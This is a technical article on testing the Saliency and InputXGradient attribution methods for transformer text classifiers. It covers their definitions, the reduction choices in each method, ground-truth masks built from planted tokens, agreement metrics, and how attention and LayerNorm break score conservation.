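# Testing Saliency and InputXGradient against known evidence in transformer text classifiers

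## How the two methods score tokens

Saliency and InputXGradient estimate how much each word in a text contributed to the output of a neural network classifier. Both start from the gradient, a set of numbers that measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, and reduce it to one score per word or word piece. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with stronger colour behind higher-scoring words. Developers use these heatmaps to check what a classifier relies on. For example, they might find that a film-review classifier responds to an actor's name instead of the opinion in the review.

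The two methods can disagree about a single prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which "eastwood" receives the highest score under one form of Saliency and the lowest under InputXGradient. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did. One way to find out which scores to trust is to run both methods on cases where the words that drove the output are already known.

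### From a review to a logit

A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, might be given the review "A dull film with one great scene." BERT is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The seven words here are common enough to stay whole, and the full stop is its own token, but a rarer word such as "unwatchable" might be split into three. The tokenizer also adds a marker at each end. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the standard-sized BERT, and adds information about the token's position.

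The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes a weighted share of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, so the vector for "scene" picks up some information from "great". A small network then transforms each vector separately. LayerNorm follows both steps, centring each vector and rescaling it to a fixed spread. After the last layer, the classifier uses the vector at the opening marker to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. If the logits are 2.1 for "negative" and −1.7 for "positive", the softmax function converts them to probabilities, giving about 98% for "negative".

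### Two scores from one gradient

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $f_c$ for the logit of class $c$. The gradient for token $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}$$

This is a vector as long as the embedding, and each entry gives the rate at which the logit changes as one coordinate of the embedding moves. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train the network, computes the gradients for all tokens in a single backward pass. If every embedding shifts by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

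$$f_c(x + \delta) \approx f_c(x) + \sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$$

Saliency keeps only the size of the gradient:

$$\text{Saliency}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert$$

With the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, the score measures how much a tiny shift can raise the logit. For shifts of length $\varepsilon$, the largest increase is about $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$, and it comes from shifting along $g_i$. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this for large language models in *Jacobian Scopes*. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, gives the largest change when each coordinate may move by at most $\varepsilon$. Both versions of Saliency measure sensitivity and are never negative, so "great" can score as high as "dull" although the two words push the logit in opposite directions.

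InputXGradient takes the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

$$\text{InputXGradient}_i = x_i \cdot g_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

Setting $\delta_i = -x_i$ in the approximation above, with the other tokens unchanged, lowers the logit by about $x_i \cdot g_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A positive score means that the token supports the class, and a negative score means that it counts against the class. The estimate may be inaccurate because it extends the slope at the full embedding all the way to zero, although the function curves. Replacing an embedding with zero also differs from deleting the word, which would shift the positions of the words after it.

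The InputXGradient dot product equals the L2 Saliency score multiplied by the length of the embedding and by the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the gradient. A token with a large gradient at right angles to its embedding therefore scores high on Saliency and zero on InputXGradient. The invented numbers below show how much the two rankings can differ. They are for the class "negative" and use embeddings of two dimensions instead of 768.

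| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Signed mean | InputXGradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| film | (1, 2) | (0.8, −0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| great | (1, −2) | (−0.9, 0.6) | 1.5 | 1.08 | −0.15 | −2.1 |

Saliency puts "great" first and "dull" last, by either norm. InputXGradient reverses the order.

Suppose a linear classifier computes $f = b + \sum_k w_k v_k$, where $v_k$ is the number of times word $k$ occurs in the review. The gradient for word $k$ is its weight $w_k$, so Saliency is $|w_k|$ and InputXGradient is $w_k v_k$, the exact amount that the word adds to the output. If "dull" has weight 1.5 and occurs twice, its Saliency is 1.5 and its InputXGradient is 3. A word with weight 2 that does not occur still has a Saliency of 2, but its InputXGradient is 0 because it adds nothing to the output. Both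 methods share their names with classes in Captum, an open-source library. *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of Captum's manual, draws the same contrast between a feature's coefficient and its total contribution.

If a linear classifier adds up $w \cdot x_i$ over all token embeddings $x_i$ with the same weight vector $w$, every token has the gradient $w$, so Saliency gives them all the same score. InputXGradient still recovers each token's exact contribution. In a transformer, Saliency can give tokens different scores only because attention and the other nonlinear steps make the gradient differ from one token to the next.

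Nonlinearity also causes trouble for both methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Saliency and InputXGradient both give the input a score of zero, even though changing it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Nonlinearity also means that InputXGradient scores need not add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the scores add up only when the model is linear. This is slightly too strict, since they also add up in networks of ReLU units without constant terms, but a transformer with LayerNorm is neither.

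### Where the methods came from

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient scores to deep image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how much a pixel matters, so they used the gradient as the weight in the closest linear approximation of the network around one image. A colour pixel has three gradient values, and they kept the largest in absolute terms. They also used the resulting maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Because a map might cover only the most telling part of an object, they extended it to neighbouring areas of similar colour before drawing the box. Their entry used a network trained with image labels alone and had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had more supervision.

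For text, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) derived the dot product differently in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. One can write a word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and the embedding layer multiplies this list by a matrix whose columns are the word embeddings. The derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. The score therefore also measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the word's own entry in the list. Denil and colleagues took the absolute value and differentiated a training loss computed with the opposite of the predicted label, whereas later authors mostly use a class score.

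In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) scored each dimension of each word by its absolute gradient alone and plotted the scores as a heatmap. They tested three recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. On "I hate the movie", "hate" received the highest scores in all three. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", only the second clause received high scores in the simplest network. Yet that network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used the first clause. Li and colleagues took this as a limit of first derivatives, which may be too rough for highly nonlinear models.

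Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied gradient by input mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT, and found that the product gave much better image maps than the gradient alone. They also ran an early test with planted evidence, in which they generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to detect whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, both occurred. In the sequence they plotted, the gradient-based scores missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. This is weak evidence about transformers because the network was convolutional and the plot shows only one sequence, but later tests on text used a similar design.

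### What the names leave open

By 2016, "the gradient method" already covered several different calculations. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on choices of this kind and that papers should report them. For Saliency, the largest choice is the reduction, the rule that turns a gradient of 768 numbers into one score. Bastings and colleagues list earlier papers that used the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the signed mean under similar names. The two norms usually rank tokens alike, but the signed mean can rank them differently because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has an L1 norm of 6 and a mean of 0. In the table above, the signed mean ranks "dull" first and "great" last, the reverse of both norms. In the tests with planted tokens, the choice of reduction matters more than almost any other.

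With InputXGradient, the ranking of tokens also depends on whether the sign of the score is kept. In the table, "dull" ranks first by signed score and "great" ranks first by absolute score. Both rankings are legitimate, but the signed one measures support for the prediction, while the absolute one measures the strength of evidence on either side. The absolute ranking will therefore do worse on a test where the correct tokens are those in favour of the prediction.

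Both methods also require choosing whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. In a classifier that uses a sigmoid to convert a single logit into a probability $p$, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. That factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the scores tiny when the model is confident (the factor is about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$). With a softmax over several logits, the gradient of the probability also depends on the gradients of the other classes' logits, so the ranking can change. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred it because it keeps confident predictions from weakening the signal. However, Bastings and colleagues note that probabilities carry information about a token's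 relative importance for one class, which a single logit lacks.

The scores can also depend on which vector is treated as the embedding. BERT adds three vectors for each token, one for the word, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to, and applies LayerNorm to the sum. A user can take the gradient at any of these points. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* demonstrates tools for both the complete embeddings and their parts, and an example notebook for TextAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers, computes scores at the output of the complete embedding block. Before LayerNorm, the word vector and the sum have the same gradient and therefore the same Saliency, but their InputXGradient scores differ because the sum also includes the position and segment vectors. LayerNorm changes both the vector and the gradient, so both scores change.

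Both methods score tokens, so getting a score for a word split into several tokens requires combining the scores of its pieces. If "unwatchable" has three pieces, adding their InputXGradient scores fits the method's definition, because the sum estimates the effect of shrinking all three to zero at once. L1 norms of the gradient can also be added. L2 norms cannot, because the length of the combined gradient is the square root of the sum of squares, so plain addition overstates the score of any split word. Some users instead take the average or highest score among the pieces.

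Captum leaves most of these choices to the user. Its Saliency class returns absolute gradients by default, and InputXGradient returns the signed product of each coordinate and its gradient, with no option for absolute values. Both return output in the same shape as the input, which for BERT means 768 numbers per token. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on film reviews that uses a related method, sums the values over the embedding dimensions and then rescales them. Summing InputXGradient's output this way gives the dot product. Summing Saliency's output gives the L1 norm, or the signed sum if the user has turned off absolute values. The signed sum ranks tokens exactly as the signed mean does. These two versions of Saliency are quite different methods, but a paper would list either as "Saliency (Captum)". Names in other software can also be misleading. In ferret, a library for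 explaining text classifiers that builds on Captum, the explainer named "Gradient" multiplies by the input by default.

### Two methods for comparison

Later tests often compare Saliency and InputXGradient with two other methods. One is Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues. It averages the gradient at points along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as an all-zero embedding, to the actual embedding, then multiplies that average by the difference between the actual embedding and the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so the input in the flat example above gets the full score of 1.

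*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple, interpretable model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. For text, LIME hides random subsets of the tokens, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the token scores.

InputXGradient is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and the gradient computed only at the input. LIME needs no gradients, but it must run the classifier many times for each text (between 100 and 3,000 times in Bastings and colleagues' experiments).

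### Four ways for a heatmap to be good

Suppose the review classifier's training data contains the nonsense token "zq" only in negative reviews, and the classifier learns to output "negative" whenever "zq" is present, regardless of the other tokens. For the input "A dull film with one great scene zq", the ground-truth mask, which lists the tokens known to be the evidence, contains only "zq".

A heatmap that colours only "dull" has high plausibility, meaning that it agrees with the evidence a person would pick, and high readability, because anyone can understand it at a glance. But it fails on localisation, which is how well the high scores fall inside the mask. It also fails on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, because this classifier would have given the same answer without "dull". Another heatmap might colour "zq" most strongly and scatter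 weaker reds and blues over all the other words. It highlights the right token, but it is tiring to read and looks implausible to anyone who expects words of opinion.

A method can have perfect localisation without being faithful to the classifier. For example, a program that always highlights the rarest token in a text would pick out "zq" every time without using the classifier at all. It would produce the same heatmap for a classifier that was trained without "zq" and was responding to "dull".

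Published work does not always keep plausibility, readability, faithfulness and localisation apart. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) measures agreement with human annotations separately from faithfulness, and warns that high agreement does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's predictions. But it assumes, without testing, that explanations which agree with people are easier for users to understand, and so ties plausibility to readability. Bastings and colleagues accept that plausible highlights may help with a task like annotating text, but hold that debugging a model requires faithfulness. They then measure faithfulness as the share of top-scored tokens that belong to a planted shortcut. As the terms are used here, that share measures localisation, and it bears on faithfulness only as far as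 the mask contains what the model used.

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted this kind of evidence from the start. They pointed out that a box around the object in an image may leave out context on which the classifier legitimately relies, such as the leaf under a butterfly. If the network used the leaf, a method that highlights it still gets a lower localisation score because of a flaw in the mask. They also could think of no empirical test that would separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the data, so they turned to axioms instead.

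## What makes a mask a ground truth, and how agreement is scored

A mask can test a heatmap only if it marks what the classifier used, which can't be determined from the text alone. In the earlier example, the mask "zq" is right only if the classifier learned the planted rule. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that the true explanation depends on both the input and the model, while a mask based on the input and its label doesn't account for the model.

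Agreement with a human outline is a score for the network and the heatmap method together, as Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. They trained a network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned one copy so that its heatmaps fell inside outlines drawn by radiologists, and another so that they fell outside. All three networks detected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, about equally well, but the hit rate of their Grad-CAM heatmaps against the outlines was 11% for the original network, 58% for the first copy and 3% for the second. Because the fine-tuning acted on the heatmaps directly, we can't tell from these figures which parts of the image each network relied on.

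When agreement is poor, either the explanation or the model may be at fault. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem. The paper exempts only tests on models simple enough to read directly, such as linear ones, and good results on those models are weak evidence about how a method performs on a transformer. It also points out that if people could extract the true importance scores from a complex model, they would not need an explanation method. Evaluators therefore need cases where they have other grounds for knowing what the model used.

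### Ways to justify a mask

Planting the evidence gives the strongest grounds for treating a mask as ground truth. Bastings and colleagues insert artificial tokens that determine the label, then check two models. The model trained with the tokens must correctly classify nearly all new texts that contain them, and a model trained without the tokens must do no better than chance on the same texts. If both hold, the first model has learned the planted rule, and the other words in those texts don't help predict the label.

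Planting without such checks can fail, because a model may ignore the new token if the original words already predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier image test. Its designers had paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and treated the background as the ground truth. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, and it reached high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone and both together. A heatmap that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct.

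Their remedy is to make the original evidence unreliable. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and then alter the input according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

If $r = 0.8$, a classifier that uses only the original words has an expected accuracy of at most 80%, so one that reaches 95% must be using the alteration. On a small test set, a classifier can exceed its expected accuracy by chance. With $r = 0.5$ and 100 test texts, one that ignores the alteration would get 65 or more right about 0.2% of the time, but this probability shrinks quickly as the test set grows.

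A model that beats the ceiling must rely on the alteration, but it may also rely on the original words. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to bound the alteration's share of the credit. Here, a Shapley value averages the accuracy a group of features adds when it comes first and when it comes last. For a nearly perfect classifier, the altered features must receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the total credit, which is 0.7 at $r = 0.8$. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random and the bound rises to 1, so the alteration should receive all the credit.

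A mask can still be too small, because a model can use the absence of a token as evidence. If "zq" appears in every negative review and in no positive one, a classifier may call a review positive because "zq" is missing. In that case, no token in the review is the evidence. For images, Zhou and colleagues masked every region that any class's alteration could have changed. For text, they avoided the problem by putting evidence in both classes. They gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article with "the" in positive reviews and with "a" in negative ones.

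Another way is to derive the mask from how the data were built. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences whose versions differ only in gendered words, and marks those words as the evidence for the gender label. This establishes which words carry information about the label, but the model may not need all of them. In "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat", "she" is enough. A pretrained model may also respond to unmarked words, for example by associating "kitchen" with women. Other datasets join texts of different classes and use the passages from each class as the mask for that class. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) does this with documents, and *TextFocus* does it with sentences. This assumes that a model that predicts "sport" found its evidence in the passage about sport.

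Even when researchers fully control the data, the correct mask may be unclear. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects on a plain background. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask covers that sphere. But a question about which objects are the same size as a brown sphere involves several objects, and they found no unique way to decide which ones are relevant. So they made several nested masks for each complex question, the smallest covering only the uniquely identified objects and the largest covering every object in the scene.

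Grammar can also supply a mask. The *hybrid documents* paper uses subject-verb agreement to test whether a method highlights the right word. In "The keys to the cabinet are", that word is "keys", because it makes the verb plural. But this is a rule of English, and the model may follow a different one. A model that copies the number of the nearest noun would get "The keys to the cabinets are" right while using the wrong noun. Correct answers support the mask better when the nearest noun differs in number from the subject, because they rule out that shortcut.

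Human annotators can mark the words that justify a label in any text, but the model may not rely on those words. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people can accept a wrong explanation, and that an expert may reject a correct one because the model has found a pattern people don't yet know. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) adds that explanations are especially useful when a model relies on artefacts that people would not expect. In those cases, a correct heatmap will differ from the annotators' marks.

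The choice of mask can change the results considerably. In the *hybrid documents* paper, the word with the largest L2 gradient was a hit in 45% of joined newsgroup texts but only 26% of human-annotated texts for one type of recurrent network, and in 25% and 7% for another. Part of the gap may reflect how many words each kind of mask covers.

*Position* (2024) objects to this kind of evaluation on the grounds that a mask may be impossible to construct, a mismatch may come from the model's behaviour, and one decision may have several equally valid explanations. It accepts masks in tightly controlled settings such as CLEVR-XAI but argues that they may be misleading elsewhere. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a measure that does not require an ideal explanation for comparison. A mask is still necessary for the narrower question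 of whether gradients can identify a known piece of evidence.

### Used by the model, or related to the label

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of ground truth: the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model learned the right relationships. The two can differ, but when someone plants a token in texts with random labels and the model learns it, that token is the ground truth under both definitions.

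*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance from the data alone, as a statistical dependence between a feature and the label. From this definition comes the Statistical Association Property. An attribution method has the property if every feature $X_j$ to which it gives importance is statistically associated with the label $Y$:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \Rightarrow X_j \not\perp Y$$

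The implication holds in only one direction, so a method may leave out features associated with the label. The matching mask contains every associated feature.

The two kinds of mask disagree about suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a two-variable example that carries over to text. Suppose reviewers write "great" once if they liked a film and never otherwise. The website adds the footer "great prices" to half of the reviews, chosen at random, and "prices" occurs nowhere else. A linear classifier subtracts the number of times "prices" occurs from the number of times "great" occurs:

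| Review | Count of "great" | Count of "prices" | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no footer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, with footer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, no footer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, with footer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, "prices" occurs in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it is unrelated to the label. A classifier that counted only "great" could not distinguish a positive review without a footer from a negative one with a footer, so its accuracy could not exceed 75%. A classifier that also used "prices" to correct that count would always be right.

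In a negative review with a footer, Saliency gives "great" and "prices" a score of 1 each, while InputXGradient gives them 1 and −1. For both methods, all of the absolute score falls inside a mask based on the model's behaviour, which contains both words, but only half falls inside a mask based on association, which contains only "great". Wilming and colleagues also analyse Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here it would give "great" 0.25 and "prices" 0, in line with the association mask.

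The case for association masks is that people use explanations to learn which features predict the outcome. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading, and a doctor who sees age highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to gender to remove gender's effect on another feature, and someone who sees gender highlighted may wrongly conclude that it predicts the outcome.

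Haufe and colleagues also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. In the footer example, deleting "prices" from a negative review changes the output from 0 to 1, which suggests the model uses the word, but deleting the whole footer leaves the output at 0. Many faithfulness tests remove features one at a time and look for a drop in performance, so they count a suppressor as important.

The case for masks based on the model is that someone debugging a classifier needs to know what it responds to, whether or not it should. If "prices" can change the output, leaving it out of the heatmap hides part of how the classifier works. Association masks can also include words that the model ignores. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that training does not guarantee that a model will use every informative feature, and that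 it may completely ignore redundant ones.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the application. They compared two versions of Shapley values. The version true to the model credits only features the model uses, while the version true to the data also credits features correlated with them. For a loan model, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values and measured the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much more when the features were ranked by the version true to the model, so that version would be more useful to an applicant who had been refused. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version true to the data recovered more of the 40. They still consider truth to the model better for most uses of explainable AI.

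Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, and they call the Statistical Association Property necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss. In *GECOBench*, Wilming and colleagues likewise expect no method to score perfectly, because agreement with the data is only one goal of an explanation.

The distinction is especially important for Saliency and InputXGradient because both use only the model and a single text, without access to the dataset's labels. For the classifier above, they would produce the same attribution scores even if "prices" really were a sign of a bad review in the data. A low agreement score against an association mask can therefore mean that the gradients correctly highlighted a suppressor, or that the model used words outside the mask. It counts against the method only if there is reason to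 think the model relied on the masked words alone.

### Measures of agreement

Let $M$ be the set of masked tokens, $k$ their number, $s_i$ the score of token $i$ and $T_k$ the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Precision@k is the share of those tokens that lie in the mask:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap M|}{k}$$

Arras and colleagues apply the same formula to pixels and call it relevance rank accuracy. Because $k$ equals the size of the mask, precision@k is also the share of the mask that the top $k$ tokens cover, so a method cannot raise its score by highlighting everything. Bastings and colleagues also report mean rank, the average number of tokens one must take from the top of the ranking to cover the whole mask, so lower values are better.

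Mass accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, takes the size of the scores into account:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scored token lies in the mask and reports the share of hits over many texts.

Suppose a text has eight tokens with scores of .30, .05, .25, .10, .05, .05, .15 and .05, and the mask contains tokens 1 and 7. The two highest-scored tokens are 1 and 3, so precision@2 is .5. Token 7 ranks third, so it takes the top three tokens to cover the mask. The tokens in the mask have .30 + .15 = .45 of the total score. Token 1 has the highest score and is in the mask, which counts as a hit in the pointing game. The table compares this heatmap with three others and with random scores.

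| Heatmap | Scores of tokens 1 to 8 | Precision@2 | Rank needed | Mass accuracy | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .30 .05 .25 .10 .05 .05 .15 .05 | .5 | 3 | .45 | Hit |
| Misses token 7 | .45 .05 .25 .10 .05 .05 .00 .05 | .5 | 8 | .45 | Hit |
| Nearly flat | .14 .12 .12 .12 .12 .12 .14 .12 | 1 | 2 | .28 | Hit |
| Token 3 on top | .31 .02 .34 .01 .01 .01 .29 .01 | .5 | 3 | .60 | Miss |
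| Random, on average | – | .25 | 6 | .25 | Hit in 25% |

Moving all of token 7's score to token 1 leaves mass accuracy unchanged, although the heatmap now misses half of the mask. *GECOBench* uses mass accuracy because a model may need only some of the masked words, and a method should not lose points for leaving out the rest. If the model needs both tokens, however, leaving one out is an error, and only the rank reflects it here, changing from 3 to 8.

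Precision@k depends on the ranking of the scores, not their size, so the nearly flat heatmap gets a perfect score even though a reader could hardly see the difference between its tokens. That heatmap's mass accuracy is barely above chance. The pointing game checks only the top token, so the last heatmap counts as a miss even though it has the highest mass accuracy of the four.

Mass accuracy also requires non-negative scores. In the negative review with a footer, InputXGradient's scores of 1 and −1 sum to zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Evaluators can take absolute values or set negative scores to zero, and the two choices can give different results. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning the values for each pixel into one score and reported the best one for each method and measure. Their results therefore show what each method can achieve when masks are already available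 to tune it.

### Why scores need a baseline

All these measures depend on how much of the text the mask covers. If the mask covered six of the eight tokens, random scores would reach an average precision of .75. Text length matters too. If the two masked tokens each score ten times as high as every other token, precision@2 is 1 in a text of any length, but mass accuracy is .77 with eight tokens and .09 with 200, because the many weak scores add up. With random scores, the average rank needed to include both masked tokens also rises from 6 to 134. Raw scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets.

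*GECOBench* handles this by scoring random numbers in the same way as the explanations. The random numbers need the same processing because adding up the scores of word pieces gives a word with three pieces about three times as much random score as an unsplit one. Simple rules that ignore the model can also do well. In the pointing game for images, always choosing the centre is a strong baseline because photographers tend to put the object there. Similarly, a text dataset with its evidence near the start would reward always choosing the first word.

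Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which some researchers read as explanations, on the beer reviews with altered articles. The recurrent network was over 97% accurate, but its attention gave the articles only 8.6% of the total weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. They then made a version in which only the articles in the second half of each review depended on the label, while those in the first half were all changed to one article chosen at random. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention, about three times their share of the words. But the uninformative articles received 12.6%, so attention could beat a random baseline and still fail to distinguish informative articles from uninformative ones.

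## What the mathematics predicts for transformers

A heatmap can also fail to match the mask because of the network's formulas. In some transformers, InputXGradient gives every token a score close to zero, whatever the text and whatever the classifier has learned. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) provides the mathematics behind this result in its analysis of where conservation breaks down.

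A method has conservation if its token scores add up to the output they explain. If the logit for "negative" is 2.1 and the scores sum to 2.1, a reader can treat each score as a share of the logit. Ali and colleagues check this property one component at a time. Suppose a component turns the numbers $x_i$ into the numbers $y_j$, and $f$ is the logit. InputXGradient can score both sets:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R(y_j) = y_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

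The component conserves the scores if both sets have the same sum. If every component does so, the whole network does too.

For a linear layer without a constant term, the InputXGradient scores sum to the output. They do not for multiplication, which attention uses, or for division, which LayerNorm uses. If $f = ab$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the gradients are 4 and 3, so each factor scores 12 and the total is 24, twice the output. If $f = a/b$ with $a = 6$ and $b = 3$, the scores are 2 and −2, which sum to 0 although the output is 2. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), a paper on image transformers, proves general versions of both results.

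### Attention adds a covariance term

An attention head computes each output vector as a weighted sum of token vectors:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i$$

The weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over match scores $q_{ij}$, which measure how well token $i$ fits the querying token $x'_j$. A token's vector therefore affects the result in two ways, as content and through the weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had already shown that adding two sets of vectors conserves the total score, while multiplying them in general does not. Ali and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 gives the size of the error for InputXGradient:

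$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors, weighting each token by its attention. It is rarely zero, because the head computes the match scores from those same vectors. Ali and colleagues assume centred inputs to keep the formula simple, but it also holds without that assumption, because each of the two extra terms in their general proof equals the covariance.

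In a one-dimensional example, two tokens have the values 1 and 0, the query has the value 1, and each match score is the product of token and query. The match scores are then 1 and 0, the softmax weights are .73 and .27, and the output is .73. InputXGradient assigns .93 to the first token, 0 to the second and .20 to the query. These sum to 1.12, which exceeds the output by .39, or twice the softmax-weighted covariance between match scores and token values.

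Ali and colleagues conclude that some attention heads will count for too much in the explanation and others for too little. This doesn't necessarily change the ranking of the tokens. If every token's score were too large by the same factor, precision@k would stay the same. The effect on the ranking depends on how unevenly the error is spread across tokens, which the proposition doesn't determine.

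### LayerNorm removes almost the whole score

Written as a formula, the core of LayerNorm is

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Proposition 3.2 states that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the factor in brackets is about one millionth, so the scores on the input side sum to almost zero even when the sum on the output side is large.

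Ali and colleagues write LayerNorm's averages as if they ran over the tokens of a text. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form, in which LayerNorm averages over the coordinates of one token's vector. The proof works for any group of numbers that LayerNorm processes together, so in a standard transformer the factor applies to each token separately. A token's InputXGradient score is the sum of $R(x_i)$ over that token's coordinates.

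This has a direct consequence for a model that applies LayerNorm to its input vectors and uses the unnormalised vectors nowhere else. It is a derivation from the formulas, not an experimental finding, and it holds whatever the rest of the network does. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ and $g_i$ for its gradient, and ignore $\varepsilon$ for the moment. Multiplying $x_i$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies its mean and its spread by $c$ as well, so LayerNorm returns the same vector and the logit stays the same. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

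$$x_i \cdot g_i = 0$$

This product is the token's InputXGradient score. Adding the same constant to every coordinate of $x_i$ also leaves the logit unchanged, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Differentiating with respect to that constant gives

$$\sum_j g_{ij} = 0$$

so the signed mean of the gradient is zero too. The length of the gradient survives, but it depends on the size of the vector:

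$$g_i(c\,x_i) = \frac{1}{c}\, g_i(x_i)$$

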